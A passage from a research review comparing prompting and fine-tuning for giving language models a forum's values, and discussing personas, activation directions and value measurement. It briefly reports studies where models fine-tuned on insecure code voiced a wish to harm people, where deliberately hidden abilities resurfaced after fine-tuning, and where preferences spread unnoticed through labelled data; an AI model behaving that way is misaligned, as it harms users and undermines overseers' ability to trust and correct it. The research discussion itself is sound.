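It is hard to tell how much compassion remained at the end because the test partly measures skill at answering questions. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and ordinary instruction training also raised a base model's score. The advantage of one kind of training over the other clearly disappeared. With a prompt, the platform can avoid this problem by attaching the same text to the retrained model, although it would need to check that the text still works.

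### Which adaptations outlast a prompt

Training lasts longer than a prompt given once at the start if it changes the model's default behavior and teaches more than a set of correct answers. The trained characters and the constitutional adapters both fit this description and held up under pressure that made a system prompt fail. The results with ethical advice and everyday situations suggest that explanations and concrete cases also help a model apply a value to new tasks, at least in some models.

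There is no comparable evidence for training on verdicts without reasons. Training on survey answers did not improve Llama's judgments of offensiveness, and training on examples of good behavior without the reasoning had little effect on Claude. This is a problem for the case for training, because its best results on community norms come from models that learned from votes and removals, which don't include reasons either. Those models may sort a forum's comments most accurately and still advise new members poorly.

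A prompt that moderators repeat remains a serious alternative to fine-tuning. Each repetition adds a few dozen tokens, and the short reminder in *ContextEcho* worked on every model tested. This approach would probably fail first when the community is obscure or a determined user keeps arguing.

Researchers could test this in a real community by comparing five versions of one open model on one forum: the default, one with a prompt at the start, one with the prompt repeated every few messages, one fine-tuned on members' votes, and one fine-tuned on members' written explanations of their decisions. The prompts should draw on the same explanations. Each version would judge comments, write replies and advise newcomers, first in a fresh conversation and then after 50,000 tokens, half of them with users who argue against the forum's norms. Members should score the replies and advice without knowing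 which version wrote them.

Every model may get worse in a long conversation, so the useful figure is how much of the advantage over the default survives:

retention = (adapted score late − default score late) / (adapted score early − default score early)

Suppose that on a late task, the default model's AUROC for judging comments falls from 0.56 to 0.54, the prompted model's from 0.66 to 0.58 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.70 to 0.66. The prompted model's advantage over the default model has then shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04, so 40% of it remains, while the fine-tuned model's has shrunk from 0.14 to 0.12, so 86% remains. The same calculation using a new task instead of a late one would measure how well the adapted values carry over.

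Partway through the test, the moderators should change one of the forum's rules and announce the change in the prompt. A good assistant would keep to the rules when a member argues against them but follow the moderators when they revise them. Training could make it harder for the assistant to follow the revision, since one-sided training can make a model ignore its prompt.

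## What the comparison shows about where a model's values are stored

A prompt that contains just a forum's name can work only if the model's weights already hold some information about that forum, so it is too simple to say that a fine-tuned model has a community's values while a prompted model only borrows them. A model can also hold a lot of information about a community's norms without ever following them. Where the values are stored therefore depends partly on what it means for a model to have a value.

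### Three senses of having a value

A model represents a value if its activations separate what fits the value from what doesn't, whether or not this affects its answers. It expresses the value on request if it can follow the value when the prompt asks it to. It acts on the value by default if its answers follow the value when the prompt names no perspective. For example, a model could represent the importance of sources on r/AskHistorians and reject unsourced answers when told to judge as a member would, but cite no sources when a user asks about Byzantine taxes without mentioning the community.

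Researchers sometimes mean different things by a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it, which measures default behavior. Zhang and colleagues mean a stable structure of preferences behind a model's judgments in many contexts, which no single set of answers can establish. The distinction matters because studies reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found substantial gaps between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

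### What a successful or failed adaptation implies

Experiments with prompts and training mostly measure what a model expresses or does by default. It is harder to infer from them what the model represents, because each result has at least two explanations.

| Result | Possible explanations | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt works | The model already represented the value, or the prompt supplied it | Give only the community's name, and test norms that the name does not reveal |
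| A prompt fails | The model lacks the value, or represents it without expressing it | Test whether the model can recognize the community's answers, then try stronger prompts and steering |
| Light training works | Training drew the value out, or taught it | Train on some norms and test others, then repeat with an invented community |

When a prompt fails to bring out a value, a control test can show that the model has the value, but it can't show that the value is absent. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models failed recognition tests but recovered after a little recognition training. Some deliberately hidden abilities also reappeared only after fine-tuning.

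Researchers need the invented community because norms tend to go together. A model trained to follow a forum's norm of demanding sources might guess that the forum also dislikes jokes, even if it has never seen the forum. If researchers combine an invented forum's norms at random, no model can have learned that combination in pretraining. Any improvement on the norms left out of training then measures how much the model gains by guessing. A larger improvement on the real forum would suggest that training had drawn out knowledge the model already had.

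### Characters learned in pretraining

One account of where a model's values come from is that pretraining stores many characters in the model, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version and credits earlier writers such as Andreas, Shanahan and janus. On this account, a model has to simulate the people in a forum discussion or a novel, including their goals and temperaments, to predict the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant pieced together from many speakers may inherit values that nobody intended.

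In a strict version of this account, training examples only serve as evidence about which character is speaking. Each example multiplies the odds between two characters by how much more likely one of them was to write it:

odds after training = odds before training × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is writing as a forum regular rather than a generic assistant. If each example is twice as likely to come from the regular as from the assistant, seven examples multiply the odds by 128 and raise the probability from 1% to 56%. The model would then also answer like a regular on subjects the examples didn't mention.

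This would explain why training on one narrow behavior sometimes changes many others. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when the user didn't ask for it to be insecure.

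In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. They could extract such directions from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and directions from early versions still steered the finished assistant. But humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. If that holds for larger models, the values of a forum like r/2007scape, where humor matters a lot, may be among the harder ones to elicit.

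The main difficulty is that training can also add behavior that probably no existing character had. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on stories about human characters. The assistant then showed those characters' traits, including arbitrary quirks such as mentioning crows or bees after an unrelated trigger. In the formula, a character whose odds start at zero stays at zero, so selection alone can't produce a new one.

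Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. In one test, the user's text describes a coin toss that decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a harmless task or one it normally avoids, and the model fills in the result. In one case it gave the side that led to the harmless task a probability of 88%, and the other side 1%. The pretrained version typically put both near 50%. The model was continuing the user's text, not the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences were affecting text outside the character they were supposed to be confined to.

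### Dispositions fixed by training

Another account defines values by behavior alone, without reference to characters. Some philosophers hold that to have a belief or desire is to be disposed to act in certain ways, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to AI agents. On this view, a model's values are whatever dispositions its training has fixed in its weights. *Utility Engineering* (2025) goes further, claiming that as models become more capable, their choices fit an increasingly consistent ranking of outcomes, so that they can be said to have value systems of their own.

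The best evidence for this account comes from studies that follow a model's stances through training. Bhatia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base models separately on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, and asked them 550 questions on contested topics. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and this probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions.

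Later preference training barely moved these stances unless its answer pairs took opposite sides. To create such pairs, the researchers had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, the effect depended on the training method:

| Method | Change in Llama-3-3B's support for immigration |
|---|---|
| DPO | +53 points |
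| SimPO, which drops DPO's comparison with the starting model | +15 points |
| PPO, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model | 0 points |

DPO moved the model only part of the way toward the opposing answers when those answers were marked as preferred. PPO's lack of effect seems to come from its penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

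Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released versions on tests of safety and alignment. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. In OLMo 3, for example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective only after DPO. This finding is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' results if OLMo's preference data contrasted harmful answers with harmless ones.

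Pretraining may also contribute to a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training, and either dataset could have drawn out stances that the base model already contained.

#### Five routes through post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They reworded each training question 25 times and built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both in either order.

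On questions the training had covered, all five routes exaggerated the imbalance in the data, so a model trained on a 70–30 mix would side with the larger group more than 70% of the time. The two routes that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least, and having the model reason before answering largely removed the exaggeration. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions the training had not covered, though less far. The training had therefore taught or drawn out something more general than a list of answers.

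The routes also differed in how easily later training could undo a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix made Llama-3.1-8B neutral, whatever its initial preference. With DPO, a balanced mix left the model close to its initial preference, and a strong preference disappeared only if the other group supplied a clear majority of the answers. Some routes that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any mix.

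Models that had similar preferences at the end of training could still react very differently to attempts to change those preferences. The table shows how often Democratic answers switched to Republican ones in versions of Llama that sided with Democrats after two training stages.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt to override earlier instructions | Last stage's weight changes scaled down | Further fine-tuning on Republican answers |
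|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had started out Republican were the hardest to change with a prompt but the easiest to change by altering their weights. Scaling down the last stage's changes brought back the Republican answers, as expected, since it moves the weights closer to their earlier state. The results of further fine-tuning are better evidence that some of the old preference remained. The gap between models that had started Republican and those that had been Democratic throughout was small after two stages, but after three the figures were 83% and 28%.

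This makes it awkward to define a model's values by its default answers, because all these models would then count as having much the same values. A broader definition could include how a model responds to pressure and retraining, but it would require deciding which of the model's dispositions are part of its values and which only reflect how easily prompts sway it.

Values also don't seem to be confined to a part of the model that deals with opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, including one of school arithmetic, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models picked up the preferences of the models that had produced the answers, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A platform could therefore pass on one forum's views without noticing if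 it used a model adapted to that forum to label data for another.

### Directions inside the model

If training selects a character, that character might be detectable in the model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* describes a search for it in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average activations in each role. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most. Consultants and reviewers are at one end, and ghosts and bards are at the other.

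The axis seems to predate post-training. The researchers took it from two assistants and used it to steer the corresponding base models. When completing "My job is to", the steered models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Post-training may therefore have based the Assistant largely on helpful human professionals.

But the axis measures how much a model is behaving like an assistant, not which values it holds. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. Moving a model along the axis might make it act less like an assistant, but that wouldn't by itself give it the values of r/2007scape.

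The model's position on the axis also isn't fixed. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character, so a prompt can shift it considerably.

A model may represent cultural adaptation as a distinct direction in its activations. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The model had the knowledge but did not use it until the prompt mentioned the country.

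The researchers then recorded how the activations of Gemma-2-9B changed when a prompt mentioned where the user lived. For each of five countries, they averaged the changes for the other four and added that average to the model's activations. If each culture had an entirely separate mechanism, this should not have helped. The figures below are averages over the five countries on two-option questions.

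| Condition | Answers that fit the culture |
|---|---|
| Question in the local language | 59% |
| With the direction from the other four countries | 67% |
| With the country's own direction | 73% |
| With the country named in the prompt | 89% |

The shared direction achieved 28% of the gain from naming the country, and the country's own direction achieved 47%. The shared direction may have only made the model avoid American answers, since one of the two options was always American. But the researchers found a similar improvement on questions with options from several cultures, though they call their evidence for a universal direction preliminary.

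The shared direction seems to activate knowledge about a country rather than store it. When researchers derive the direction from the other four countries, it contains nothing specific to Turkey, so it must help the model use knowledge about Turkey that is stored elsewhere. However, the questions were mostly about names, cities and cultural facts. Nobody has shown that the same direction brings out a country's views on divorce, let alone a forum's views on short answers.

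### Whether models have stable values at all

All of this assumes that models have values to locate. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the strongest case for doubting that. It tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the options or having the models reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

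The instability extended to choices. The models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. (This is more than a change of wording, since people also revise their judgments when they have to justify them.)

Prompting the models to answer as people from a given country did not make them resemble those people. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94, so much of the failure came from the handwritten prompt.

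Khan and colleagues also challenge the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. That study made the model choose between two outcomes. GPT-4o again favored some countries when Khan and colleagues used a scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time they offered it. This counts against a deep national bias, but it is poor evidence that the model has no values, because with the neutral option the model consistently treated all lives as equal, which is itself a value.

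*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) supports the doubts about measurement. It argues that an answer can't reliably represent a model's values if it changes when the same question is asked differently. According to a summary in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the study also found that three common ways of measuring values were sensitive to small changes in the input and predicted behavior only weakly.

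Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a partial reply. They gave 12 models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used, in 30 wordings with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries, so a model's exact coordinates are unreliable. The models' general lean is still reliable, because with the neutral tone, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in the half that represents self-expression values.

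The ratio's denominator is the difference between models, so a value that all models share counts as no signal, however consistently each of them expresses it. A high ratio means that answers to the question don't distinguish one model from another, but the models may still have a view.

Models may be most sensitive to wording where their stance is weak. Dividing the odds of an answer by 3 lowers its probability from 50% to 25%, but only from 99% to 97%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models that had sided with Republicans throughout their training gave up only 2% of their Republican answers when prompted to. Khan and colleagues accept that values may be stable in particular circumstances, but object to broad conclusions drawn from narrow tests.

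### Which explanations remain

Pretraining and post-training both shape a model's values. Fine-tuning can change the defaults, since one base model became neutral or supportive on immigration depending on its fine-tuning data. Some dispositions predate post-training, because directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. Models also have some stable values, at least among the preferences that training has reinforced.

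The persona selection and fixed dispositions accounts both remain tenable, partly because they answer different questions. Persona selection is a theory of where a model's dispositions come from, while the fixed dispositions account is about what it means to have a value. One can consistently hold that pretraining supplies most of a model's dispositions and supervised fine-tuning determines which become the default. The accounts conflict only if someone claims that training never adds anything new, which is hard to defend given the arbitrary quirks in *Story Imprinting*.

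It is still unclear where a model stores the norms of a particular community. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning can't settle this, because a prompt can succeed or fail whether or not the model already represented those norms. Evidence from inside models covers broad traits, the assistant's manner and cultural facts. It may not apply to the tastes of a single forum, which appear far less often in pretraining text.

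The published checkpoints of a model like OLMo 3 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could look in the base model's activations for a direction that separates comments r/AskHistorians approves of from those it rejects, and check that it works less well for r/science. They could then fine-tune the model on the forum's votes and remove that direction from the fine-tuned model's activations. If most of the improvement from fine-tuning disappeared, the training had probably built on a distinction the base model already made. If the improvement survived, it would have to depend on something else, either new or learned in pretraining. Repeating the test on a forum that opened after pretraining ended would help distinguish these two possibilities.
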